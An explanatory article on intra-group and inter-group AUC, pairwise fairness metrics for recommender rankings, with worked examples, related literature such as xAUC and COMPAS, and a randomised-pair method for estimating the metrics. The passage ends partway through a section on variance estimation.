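# Intra-group and inter-group AUC: measuring and reducing unfairness between item groups in recommender rankings

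## Ranking by predicted clicks, item groups, and the AUC

Intra-group and inter-group AUC measure whether a recommender system, the software that chooses posts, videos or products for each user, ranks one group of items lower than users' interest in them warrants. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a standard score for how well a model ranks wanted items above unwanted ones. Researchers at Google introduced the two measures for recommenders in 2019, along with a training method for narrowing the gaps between groups.

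Suppose a social network's feed places posts by one demographic group thirty positions too low, and most people stop scrolling before they get that far. Users who would have clicked those posts never see them, and the people who wrote them lose readers. The click log doesn't record this loss, because nobody can click a post that never reached their screen. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, 2019) gives this example and a similar one about website comments, where a group has less of a voice if personalised sorting pushes its comments down.

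Complaints of this kind are hard to settle from outside. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* covers a wave of posts in which women reported more reach after they hid their gender or made themselves appear male. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* mentions claims of up to 700% more impressions for the same post under a man's profile. LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use age, race or gender as a signal for visibility in the feed. Both sides could be right, because a model with no gender input can still rank women's posts too low if other inputs, such as wording or an author's past popularity, correlate with gender. But the reports are anecdotes, and people who saw a dramatic jump had more reason to write about it.

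There is firmer evidence that a post's rank depends on more than its content. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) analyzes tens of thousands of cases in which the same text appeared more than once in a single snapshot of a feed on Bluesky, another social network. The copies got unequal exposure, and the differences were associated with the author's history on that feed. The paper did not study demographic groups, but where an author's history affects ranking, a group with a different history can fare differently even if the ranker uses no demographic data.

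### How a recommender builds a list

A large platform cannot run an elaborate model over millions of items every time someone opens the app, so it splits the work into two stages. Each request for recommendations, with its user and its context (time of day, device), is a *query*. Fast, coarse retrieval systems use the query to select a *candidate set* from the full catalogue. A heavier model, the *ranker*, then scores every candidate, and the user sees the K highest-scoring items in order of score. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several sources supply the candidates and the ranker has a few hundred milliseconds to score hundreds of them per request. In search ranking on the shopping platform Shopee, a request can involve up to 4,096 candidates, according to *OneRank* (2026).

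The ranker predicts what the user might do, rather than predicting "relevance" directly. Beutel and colleagues' system predicts the click and the *engagement* after it, such as time spent or a purchase. LinkedIn's model predicts several actions, including a long stay on the post and a like, comment or share. The ranker of Google Discover, a feed of articles from the open web, has 11 outputs of this kind, according to *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026).

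Since a list needs one order, a formula has to merge the predictions into one score. Shopee's is unusually explicit:

score = a · P(click) · P(purchase) · price + b · P(click) · ad revenue + c · relevance

The company tunes the weights a, b and c to balance user experience against business goals. In an invented example that uses only the first term, a $10 phone case with a click probability of 0.05 and a purchase probability of 0.10 scores 0.05. A $40 lamp with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05 scores 0.06, so it ranks above the phone case even though people are less likely to click it.

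Rules can change the order of items after the model makes its predictions. X, formerly Twitter, released its feed code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that the program merges the predictions, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and then adjusts the scores of accounts the user does not follow before sorting. A hand-set weight or rule can therefore put a group at a disadvantage, as can a bad prediction. For this reason, Beutel and colleagues compute their metrics on the merged score, which determines the order.

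Some newer designs separate the two stages less sharply. In *UNIQUE* (2026), a single model learns both to generate candidates and to score them. It still generates a compact candidate set before the fine-grained scoring, so the terms for the two stages still apply.

### Learning from single items, showing an order

The user sees an order, yet most rankers learn from one item at a time. Each training example is one item that the system once showed to one user, with a record of what the user did. LinkedIn's new ranker, for instance, learns with the binary cross-entropy loss. For a click label y (1 or 0) and a predicted probability ŷ, the loss is

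−[y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)]

This penalises the model for being far from what happened with that item. Nothing in it refers to the other items on the screen.

Beutel and colleagues call such item-by-item prediction pervasive in practice. One reason is that the logs already record data item by item. Another is that the merging formulas need real probabilities. For example, multiplying a click probability, a purchase probability and a price gives expected revenue only if both probabilities are accurate.

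A smaller error on single items does not guarantee a better order. Suppose a user clicks the first of two posts and ignores the second. One model predicts 0.30 for the clicked post and 0.31 for the ignored one. Its squared errors add up to 0.59, but it ranks the wrong post first. Another model predicts 0.10 and 0.05. Its squared errors add up to 0.81, which is worse, but it ranks the posts correctly.

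### The AUC, worked by hand

Engineers use the AUC to judge the order itself. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive (here, a clicked item) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative (an unclicked one). Beutel and colleagues call this pairwise accuracy, and *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) likewise equates overall pairwise accuracy with the standard AUC.

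Here is a list of five posts, in the order of their scores. The user clicked A and D.

| Post | Score | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | yes |
| B | 0.09 | no |
| C | 0.07 | no |
| D | 0.04 | yes |
| E | 0.02 | no |

Pairing each of the two clicked posts with each of the three unclicked ones gives six pairs. A outranks B, C and E, which gives three correct pairs. D outranks E but ranks below B and C, which gives one correct pair and two wrong ones. Four of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

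The name AUC comes from a second way to compute the same number. A line starts at the origin and follows the list from the top. It goes up by 1/2 at each clicked post, since there are two of them, and right by 1/3 at each unclicked post, since there are three. This line is the ROC curve, which plots the share of clicked posts above a cut-off against the share of unclicked posts above it as the cut-off moves down the list. Here the line rises to 1/2 at A, moves right at B and C, rises to 1 at D and moves right at E. The area under it is 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3.

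An AUC of 1 means that every clicked item ranks above every unclicked one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring all five leaves it at 0.67. Swapping C and D raises it to 0.83.

Small differences in AUC matter in practice. Hertel and colleagues train LinkedIn's ranker item by item but choose between designs largely by AUC, and they report changes as small as 0.01%. Adding information about each candidate item's existing popularity raised the AUC for long stays by 2.5%, a large gain by that standard.

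The standard AUC draws its positive and negative items from all the data, so the two may come from different users' lists. Suppose two users have equally many impressions, and one clicks half of the items shown while the other clicks a hundredth. A model that gives every item its user's average click rate cannot rank either user's list, because all the items in a list tie. Its pooled AUC is still about 0.82, because most clicks come from the first user and most non-clicks from the second. Beutel and colleagues avoid this by comparing only items from the same query and candidate set, since those items compete for the same places.

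### Three senses of fairness, and fairness to whom

Most ideas about fairness between groups in machine learning come from work on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and three of them recur throughout this subject.

*Equality of opportunity*, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro formulated in 2016, requires that people who deserve the favourable decision have the same chance of getting it in every group. For example, among loan applicants who would repay, a bank must approve the same share of each group.

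*Statistical parity* requires each group to get favourable outcomes in proportion to its size, regardless of individual merit. If a fifth of the candidates belong to one group, about a fifth of the top places should go to it.

*Calibration* requires that predicted probabilities match the actual rates of positive outcomes within each group. For example, if a model gives each of 100 objects a 90% chance of being positive, about 90 of them should turn out positive (Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner, 2019, *FARE*).

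Kuhlman and colleagues note that a system cannot necessarily satisfy all such criteria at once. Calibration is also separate from the AUC, as LinkedIn's earlier ranker illustrates. Its training data keep only one in ten of the impressions without a click. If 10 of 1,000 impressions got a click, about 109 impressions remain, and the click rate in the data rises from 1% to about 9%. A model trained on those data overstates click probabilities roughly ninefold unless engineers correct for it. But the sampling multiplies the odds of a click by ten for every item, so it doesn't change the order of items by predicted click probability or the AUC.

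Intra-group and inter-group AUC are equality-of-opportunity metrics in which the deserving item is the one the user clicked. A bank approves loans for everyone above a certain score, but a feed has no such cut-off. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a clicked item with a predicted click probability of 0.6. The prediction is 0.4 too low, but the item may still be at the top of the list if every rival scores below 0.6, or far down if many score above it. They therefore replace "scored above the cut-off" with "scored above an unclicked item in the same candidate set", and compare how often that holds for each group.

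Fairness here means fairness to the items and the people who provide them, such as writers of posts and sellers of goods. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) also considers these providers. A low rank can lead to an even lower one. Kuhlman and colleagues give the example of colleges, where a poor rank drives away talented applicants and so makes the next rank worse.

Rankings can also be unfair to users. For example, a social network might rank posts on some topic too low for women but correctly for men. Beutel and colleagues point out that the same metrics apply here, if all of them are computed separately for each group of users and the results compared.

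### Where the group metrics came from

The use of AUC to find bias between groups came to recommender research from the automatic detection of abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, worked on a model that scored Wikipedia discussion comments for toxicity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. People who use such models often sort comments by score instead of deleting everything above a cut-off, so Dixon and colleagues used the AUC to build a bias measure that needs no cut-off. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and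 colleagues, 2019) extended this measure into a set that covers the different ways a group's scores can be biased.

Three works from 2019 then arrived at much the same method. They sorted the pairs by the groups of the two items and compared accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. Beutel and colleagues, who cite Dixon's work as the closest predecessor of their own, did this for recommenders, using clicks as the sign of what users want.

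Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, came to the cross-group AUC, which they named xAUC, through criminal justice. The maker of COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, had defended it against charges of racial bias partly by pointing to similar AUCs within each racial group. Kallus and Zhou objected that officials use such scores to rank all defendants together, so a Black defendant's rank also depends on comparisons with white defendants, which a within-group AUC leaves out.

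Kuhlman and colleagues studied rankings in general, such as those of colleges or borrowers, and counted the pairs that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order. They believed that nobody had yet applied criteria based on prediction error to fair ranking. Their method requires the true order of all the items, which an auditor may know for past borrowers, but a recommender has only each user's clicks on the few items it showed them.

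## Definitions of intra-group and inter-group AUC

### Pairwise accuracy, overall and by group

If a user clicks one of twenty candidates, that item belongs above the other nineteen, but the click gives no order among the nineteen. Beutel and colleagues therefore define their metrics on pairs of one clicked and one unclicked item, both from the candidate set of the same query. They start from the ranker's pairwise accuracy:

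A = P( score(j) > score(j′) | the user clicks j and not j′, both in the same candidate set )

Here score(j) is the merged score that determines the order of the list, and the probability is taken over all such pairs from all queries. Click logs cover only the items the ranker showed, so estimating this probability requires an experiment with randomly chosen pairs.

Each item belongs to group 0 or group 1. A(g,:) is the accuracy on pairs whose clicked item belongs to group g, whatever the group of the unclicked item. The simplest fairness check compares A(0,:) with A(1,:). Beutel and colleagues classify pairs by the clicked item's group because they want to know whether wanted items rank high, and the click marks the wanted item.

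This accuracy is related to an item's position in the list, which equals the size of the candidate set minus the number of items it outranks. An item that outranks two of the five other items is therefore fourth of six. Beutel and colleagues prove that if A(0,:) and A(1,:) are equal, clicked items from both groups have the same average position. The proof requires the size of the candidate set to be independent of the group. If clicks on group 1 came mostly from queries with large candidate sets, those items would rank lower on average at the same accuracy.

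### Two rankings with the same accuracy

A single number per group can hide a lot, as an example from Beutel and colleagues shows. The example has three candidates in group A and three in group B. The user clicks A1 on one query and B1 on another.

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
| Clicked item | A1 | B1 |
| Rivals it outranks | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
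| Rivals from its own group | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rivals from the other group | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In both queries, the clicked item ranks fourth and the accuracy is 2/5. In the first query, most of the items ranked above A1 are also from group A, so group A as a whole still ranks high. In the second, every B item ranks below every A item, although the user wanted a B item. Beutel and colleagues consider the second mistake worse because the ranker puts one group first whatever the user prefers.

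A single list like this could be due to chance, but the metrics average over many queries. A group is at a disadvantage if its clicked items are repeatedly ranked below the other group's items in this way.

### Four cells and two criteria

To separate the two kinds of mistake, Beutel and colleagues split the pairs a second time, by the group of the unclicked item:

A(g,h) = P( score(j) > score(j′) | the user clicks j and not j′, j in group g, j′ in group h, both in the same candidate set )

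With two groups this gives four numbers.

| | Unclicked item from group 0 | Unclicked item from group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicked item from group 0** | A(0,0), intra-group | A(0,1), inter-group |
| **Clicked item from group 1** | A(1,0), inter-group | A(1,1), intra-group |

Each fairness criterion is an equation between two of these cells:

- Intra-group pairwise fairness: A(0,0) = A(1,1)
- Inter-group pairwise fairness: A(0,1) = A(1,0)

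Neither equation sets a minimum AUC. A ranker with A(0,1) = A(1,0) = 0.3 satisfies the inter-group criterion, as does one with 0.9 in both cells, and a ranker can also reach equality by getting worse for the group it used to serve better. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, among models that assign ordered labels such as "bad", "okay" and "good", both a perfect model and one that gives everyone the same label satisfy the pairwise criterion. In a recommender, a ranker that scored every item alike would have 0.5 in all four cells if ties count as half. The criteria are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of ranking quality.

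A model can meet one criterion and badly fail the other. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* includes a model trained on the records of 27,234 law students to predict their undergraduate grade averages. The student with the higher true average corresponds to the clicked item. The model's accuracy was 65.3% on pairs of men and 65.4% on pairs of women, so it was almost perfectly fair by the intra-group criterion. On mixed pairs, it was right 79.5% of the time when the woman had the higher average but only 49.0% of the time when the man did. The reverse can also happen. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) constructed scores with balanced inter-group AUCs but unequal intra-group AUCs, because the positives and negatives of one group overlapped much more than those of the other.

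### The weighted sum behind a group's accuracy

The accuracy for a group is a weighted average of its two cells. For clicked items from group g, with h the other group,

A(g,:) = w · A(g,g) + (1 − w) · A(g,h)

where w is the share of those pairs in which the unclicked item also comes from group g. In the first list above, A1 has two rivals from its own group and three from the other, so the sum is 2/5 · 0 + 3/5 · 2/3 = 2/5. In the second it is 2/5 · 1 + 3/5 · 0 = 2/5.

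The weights depend on how many items each group has among the candidates. Suppose a ranker has A(0,0) = A(1,1) = 0.75, A(0,1) = 0.90 and A(1,0) = 0.50. The intra-group gap is zero and the inter-group gap is 0.40. With the cells fixed, the group accuracies still move with the size of group 1:

| Group 1's share of the unclicked items | A(0,:) | A(1,:) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.200 |
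| 10% | 0.765 | 0.525 | 0.240 |
| 1% | 0.752 | 0.503 | 0.249 |

When group 1 is small, nearly all the items that any item is compared with come from group 0. A(0,:) is then almost equal to A(0,0), and A(1,:) to A(1,0). Comparing A(0,:) with A(1,:) therefore mixes an intra-group cell with an inter-group one, and here it shows little more than half of the inter-group gap. Because the weights vary with group size, Beutel and colleagues prefer to treat each cell as a separate probability.

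The overall AUC hides even more. Kallus and Zhou show that it is a weighted sum of all four cells, where each cell's weight is the clicked group's share of the positives times the unclicked group's share of the negatives. If group 1 supplies 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives in the example, the overall AUC is 0.749, even though the ranker has a gap of 0.40. A ranker with 0.75 in every cell has no gap, and its overall AUC is 0.750.

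### Conditioning on engagement

So far a click counts the same whether the user stays for ten minutes or leaves at once. Beutel and colleagues see a risk in this, because a metric built on clicks alone may reward clickbait that users don't end up valuing. Their full definitions therefore compare clicked items that led to the same amount of engagement. If z is the engagement after the click, the inter-group criterion becomes

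A(0,1 | z) = A(1,0 | z) for every value of z

and the intra-group criterion changes in the same way.

Publishers in group 1 might write more misleading headlines than those in group 0, so that readers often click and leave within three seconds. A ranker that also predicts reading time would place such articles low. A(1,0) computed from clicks alone would then be low, and the obvious way to raise it would be to promote the misleading articles. Conditioning on reading time compares three-second visits to group 1 with three-second visits to group 0, and three-minute visits with three-minute visits. Any remaining difference is in how the ranker places equally satisfying items.

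In practice z is a continuous quantity such as time, so Beutel and colleagues divide its range into levels. They used four levels in their experiments, which gives sixteen probabilities across the four cells. To get a single figure, they took a simple average over the levels, so a level with few clicks counts as much as one with many.

The condition applies only to the clicked item because nobody can observe how long the user would have stayed with the item they passed over. Suppose a user clicks a quiz, leaves after five seconds, and ignores a documentary that would have held them for an hour. If the ranker put the documentary first because it predicted long viewing, the pair still counts as an error, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the ranker was right. Beutel and colleagues therefore condition on z instead of testing the ranker's engagement predictions on pairs.

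The criteria also do not favour satisfying items over unsatisfying ones. They require equality between groups at each level of engagement but do not constrain how the levels rank relative to each other. A ranker could place five-second clicks above ten-minute clicks and still pass, as long as it did so for both groups alike.

### Pairs from one query and pairs from a population

Kallus and Zhou's xAUC has the same form as an inter-group cell, but it draws its pairs from a single pool of cases, since officials rank all defendants together. It compares every positive case in one group with every negative case in the other and gives the share of pairs in which the positive case ranks higher. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to rank defendants who would not reoffend above those who would commit violent crimes. The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants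 and 0.701 for white defendants. Across groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a white defendant who did in 60.4% of pairs, while a white defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a Black defendant who did in 81.3%.

A recommender ranks items separately for each user, so pooling pairs across users can show a gap between groups that no user's list contains. Take again a model that scores every item at the user's average click rate, so that all the items in a list tie. One user clicks 50% of the items shown and another clicks 10%, with 1,000 impressions each. Group 0 items make up 90% of the first user's impressions, and group 1 items make up 90% of the second user's. Within each list, every cell is 0.5, so there is no gap. When the pairs are pooled, A(0,1) is about 0.96 and A(1,0) about 0.26, because most clicks on group 0 come from the user with high scores and most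 non-clicks on group 1 come from the user with low scores.

For rankings, *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* compares items only within a query, as Beutel and colleagues' definition does. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, call ranking by query "fundamentally different" from scoring a single population. An xAUC value from lending or criminal justice therefore doesn't carry over to a feed, even though the formulas are similar.

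Restricting pairs to one query does not remove the influence of the users altogether. The average still runs over all queries, and clicks on the two groups may come from different people. Suppose a ranker works well for frequent users and poorly for casual ones, and slightly favours group 1 for both:

| | A(0,1) | A(1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Casual users | 0.55 | 0.60 |

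If 80% of the clicks on group 0 come from frequent users and 80% of the clicks on group 1 come from casual users, the averages are 0.79 for A(0,1) and 0.66 for A(1,0). Group 1 then appears disadvantaged, although the ranking slightly favours it for each kind of user. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, a paper with Beutel among its authors, found this in a real system. They measured exposure instead of pairwise accuracy, but they place the pairwise metrics among those that average across users. For exposure they split the aggregate gap (group 1 minus group 0) into two parts, summed over users u:

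aggregate gap = Σ Z · C₀C₁/(C₀ + C₁) · (gap for user u) + Σ (C₁/ΣC₁ − C₀/ΣC₀) · N · (performance for user u)

C₀ and C₁ are the numbers of relevant items in each group, where a relevant item is one the user would want. Z is the constant 1/ΣC₀ + 1/ΣC₁. N is the share of items that are not relevant to the user, and performance is how much more exposure relevant items get than irrelevant ones. The first sum adds up the differences that individual users see, with most weight on users who want items from both groups. The second sum is positive if the items in group 1 are relevant mostly to users whom the ranker serves well, and it can be large even when the first is zero.

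An engineer might want to know only the average gap per user. Nobody can compute each user's gap directly, because a recommender seldom learns about more than one relevant item per request. Prost and colleagues estimate the average by reweighting the data so that the relevant items of both groups come from users with the same characteristics, such as past activity. In 160 simulations, the aggregate gap differed from the true average gap per user by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9. In the real recommender, relevant items from one group had lower exposure than those from the other in the aggregate data, but higher exposure after reweighting.

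A poor result on each figure needs a different fix. If a group does poorly because its audience is casual users, improving recommendations for those users would help it, whereas correcting the group's scores would push its items further above competing items they already outrank.

### More than two groups, and attributes without groups

With K groups, the four cells become a K by K matrix. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* illustrates this with students who search for restaurants and prefer cheap ones. Each row gives the cuisine of the cheaper restaurant, which should rank higher, and each column gives the cuisine of the more expensive one.

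| Cheaper restaurant | vs Chinese | vs Mexican | vs French | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mexican | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Column average | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The row averages are the A(g,:) of the two-group case, weighted by how often each pairing occurs. Mexican and Chinese restaurants have the same row average, below that of French ones. The columns show that expensive Chinese restaurants rank below the cheaper restaurants that should beat them in only 56% of pairs. Even among Chinese restaurants alone, the ranker does little better than chance, so its main problem there is telling cheap from expensive.

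The strictest criterion in that paper, *pairwise equal opportunity*, requires every cell of the matrix to have the same value. The number of cells grows with the square of K, so ten groups give a hundred cells, many of them with few pairs. A looser criterion, *marginal equal opportunity*, requires only equal row averages. It is more practical when data are scarce or when no model can make all the cells equal. With two groups, it is the same as Beutel and colleagues' simplest check, which doesn't split the pairs by the unclicked item's group, and it can miss the same problems.

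Some attributes, such as age or income, have an order but no natural groups. For these, the paper replaces the two inter-group cells with the accuracy on pairs where the item that should rank higher has the larger attribute value, and the accuracy on pairs where it has the smaller value. A model is fair by this definition if the two accuracies are equal. In a test on 1,994 US communities, a model predicted each community's crime rate per head, and the attribute was the percentage of Black residents. The model ordered 90.4% of pairs correctly when the community with the higher crime rate had the larger percentage of Black residents, but only 57.7% when it had the smaller percentage. This comparison doesn't require a cut-off between "Black" and "other" communities.

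There is some disagreement about whether the intra-group and inter-group cells should match. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* gives a reason to treat them separately. If raters choose which videos to rate, sports fans will rate sports videos well and cooks will rate cooking shows well. Fewer people can judge a sports video against a cooking show, so the labels for mixed pairs are less reliable, and one may want to require equality only within each kind of pair. For a service whose listeners rarely compare jazz with country music, it may be sensible to drop the cross-group condition. Unreliable labels are less of a concern for clicks on pairs from one list, where a single user has both items on the screen and picks one.

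Yang and colleagues object that separate equations leave room for unfairness. In their hiring example, a qualified applicant outranks an unqualified one of the same gender 80% of the time and one of the other gender 60% of the time. Both criteria hold, but if most applicants are men, a qualified woman is mostly compared with men, whom she is less likely to outrank. If men make up 90% of the unqualified applicants, the weighted sum shows that a qualified man outranks an unqualified applicant 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 78% of the time, and a qualified woman does so 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 62% of the time.

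The same thing could happen in a feed whose ranker orders sports videos well and cooking shows well but predicts poorly which of the two a user wants. The smaller group would fare worse even though neither gets special treatment. Yang and colleagues would ideally have all four cells equal, as pairwise equal opportunity requires, so that group size no longer matters. Their training method instead maximizes the lowest of the four cells. Their objection is sound when one group is much smaller than the other, provided the labels for mixed pairs are reliable.

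### The names in different papers

The literature has several names for the same cells.

| Work | Two items from one group | Items from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | intra-group pairwise accuracy | inter-group pairwise accuracy |
| Kallus and Zhou | within-group AUC | xAUC |
| *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* | within-group pairwise accuracy | cross-group pairwise accuracy |
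| Borkan and colleagues | subgroup AUC | BNSP AUC and BPSN AUC |
| Yang and colleagues | intra-group AUC | inter-group AUC |

Recent papers still use the older names. *FairPOT* (2025) keeps xAUC, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses intra-group and inter-group AUC. The second paper also changes the comparison by measuring how far each cell lies from the overall AUC. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) states that Kallus and Zhou's measure and inter-group pairwise fairness are the same. The formulas do match, if one ignores where the pairs come from.

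Borkan and colleagues abbreviate "background negative, subgroup positive" as BNSP and "background positive, subgroup negative" as BPSN, where the background is everything outside the subgroup. With the subgroup as group 1, these are A(1,0) and A(0,1) in the notation used here. Vogel and colleagues use the name BNSP for a version with negatives from both groups, A(1,:).

Kuhlman and colleagues count wrongly ordered pairs of items instead of correctly ordered ones. As *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) explains, a group's "rank equality" error goes up each time one of its items wrongly ranks above an item from the other group. A high error for group 0 therefore corresponds to a low A(1,0). Their "rank calibration" error counts the times a group's items wrongly rank above items from any group, including its own.

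Papers also differ in the sign of the gap. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* uses the names IntraAcc and InterAcc for gaps, the unprotected group's accuracy minus the protected group's, so a positive number means the protected group does worse. Kallus and Zhou put the disadvantaged group first, so their gap for the COMPAS data is negative, at −0.21.

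## Estimating the metrics from randomised pairs of items

A platform has to estimate each cell A(g,h) from user behaviour. The ordinary click log is a poor source because it covers only items the system has already shown. Carterette and Chandar point out in *Offline Comparative Evaluation with Incremental, Minimally-Invasive Online Feedback* that a new ranker may bring up items no user has seen.

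The clicks that the log does contain depend partly on position. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, describe a search engine for academic papers whose users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries. When the engine moved the fiftieth result into first or second place, users clicked it more often than that. A common model of this effect, set out in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), multiplies two probabilities:

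P(click) = P(the item is relevant to the user) · P(the user examines that position)

An invented example shows what this does to the group metrics. Each user is shown one item from each group and wants exactly one of the two, with either equally likely. The current ranker puts the group 0 item on top in 70% of pairs, regardless of which item the user wants. Users always examine the upper item but examine the lower one only half the time, so they click a wanted lower item only half the time. A second ranker reverses the order of every pair.

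| | Current ranker, true | Current ranker, from the log | Reversed ranker, true | Reversed ranker, from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(0,1) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| A(1,0) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| All pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

For the first entry from the log, 0.70 of the wanted group 0 items are on top, and users always click them. The other 0.30 are below, and users click them half the time, so the estimate is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15) = 0.82. The two rankers are equally accurate, but the one that produced the log looks twice as good as the other in estimates from that log. Using the log also shrinks the inter-group gap from 0.40 to 0.36.

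One remedy, inverse propensity scoring, weights each click by one over the probability that users examine its position. Here a click on a lower item counts double, and A(0,1) returns to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) cites a proof that such an estimator is unbiased if every relevant item has some chance of being examined. But according to the same paper, existing methods implicitly assume that an "average" user produced the clicks. This assumption is risky for a fairness metric. If the people who want group 1 items examine the lower place only a quarter of the time, doubling their clicks gives an A(1,0) of 0.46 instead of 0.30. Attention can also depend on layout, such as both row and column in a grid.

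### The experiment, step by step

Beutel and colleagues avoid estimating these probabilities. They run a small experiment on the live recommender instead:

1. The system sets aside a small percentage of queries. This removes no bias, but it limits the cost, since users in the experiment see items that the ranker might have placed far down.
2. For each of these queries, the system draws two items at random from the candidate set. This removes the ranker's influence on which items get feedback. An item that it would put in 400th place is as likely to appear as its first choice.
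3. The system shows the two items in positions two and three. An item's visibility therefore no longer depends on its score.
4. The system also randomises which of the two comes first. Position three may still draw fewer clicks than position two, but each item is equally likely to be there.
5. If the user clicks one of the items, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and the engagement that followed.
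6. Analysts sort the engagement into buckets, the levels described earlier, to guard against clickbait.

To estimate a cell, an engineer takes the recorded pairs that belong to it, has the ranker score both items in each, and counts how often the clicked item scores higher. In the example above, because the order is random, users examine a wanted item 75% of the time regardless of its group or score. The estimates are then 0.70 and 0.30, which are the correct values. The same pairs can also test a ranker that has never gone live, as long as it uses the same candidate sets.

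Radlinski and Joachims had earlier proposed a less disruptive design for search, called FairPairs. It groups neighbouring results into pairs and swaps each pair with a probability of 50%, so no result moves by more than one place. It treats a click on the lower result as a preference for that result over the one above. The swaps affect users little, but FairPairs compares only items that the ranker already placed next to each other, whereas estimating the AUC requires pairs from the whole candidate set.

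FairPairs ignores clicks on the upper result because eye-tracking studies had found that people read results from top to bottom and are less likely to look at the result just below one they click. This behaviour also affects the later experiment, since a user who clicks the item in position two may never have considered the one in position three. Some items recorded as unclicked were therefore never examined, and a few of them would have appealed to the user. This should matter little where users want only a few percent of the items they see.

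### How many pairs a cell needs

The estimate of a cell is a proportion: out of n recorded pairs, the ranker orders a share p correctly. If the pairs are independent, the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.024 for 400 pairs and 0.005 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 0.55 to 0.65 with 400 pairs and from 0.59 to 0.61 with 10,000.

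The standard error of a gap is the square root of the sum of the two cells' squared standard errors. If one cell has 400 pairs and the other 10,000, the gap has a standard error of 0.025. Almost all of it comes from the smaller cell, so adding pairs to the larger one would hardly help. Each cell needs about 740 pairs for a gap of 0.05 to be just distinguishable from zero, and about 18,400 for a gap of 0.01.

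Small groups make this expensive. Beutel and colleagues studied a group that made up about 0.2% of all items. Suppose a group has that share of every candidate set, its items are as likely to get clicks as any others, and the experiment records a million pairs:

| Items in the pair | Expected pairs | Standard error of a cell at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from outside the group | 996,004 | 0.0005 |
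| One from each | 3,992, or 1,996 per inter-group cell | 0.011 |
| Both from the group | 4 | 0.24 |

Splitting the inter-group cells into four engagement levels leaves about 500 pairs in each, with a standard error of 0.022. The small group's intra-group cell has too few pairs to be useful. Real candidate sets are personalised, so a group's items will cluster in the lists of people who like them, producing more intra-group pairs than the table suggests. But Beutel and colleagues used a random half of their pairs for the training penalty, leaving only the other half for evaluation, which raises every standard error by about 40%.

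An engineer could draw more pairs that contain an item from the small group. This doesn't bias a cell's estimate, provided each query gets the weight it would have had under purely random drawing. The shares of pairs used to compute A(g,:) would need the same correction.

The formula understates the error when pairs overlap, for example when one user supplies fifty of them. The problem is greatest in a pooled comparison like Kallus and Zhou's, where a hundred positives and 10,000 negatives make a million pairs, but there are still only a hundred different positives. For this situation, Kallus and Zhou point to a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. It computes the share of negatives that each positive outranks, and the share of positives that outrank each negative. The variance of the AUC is then approximately

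(variance of the positives' shares) / (number of positives) + (variance of the negatives' shares) / (number of negatives)

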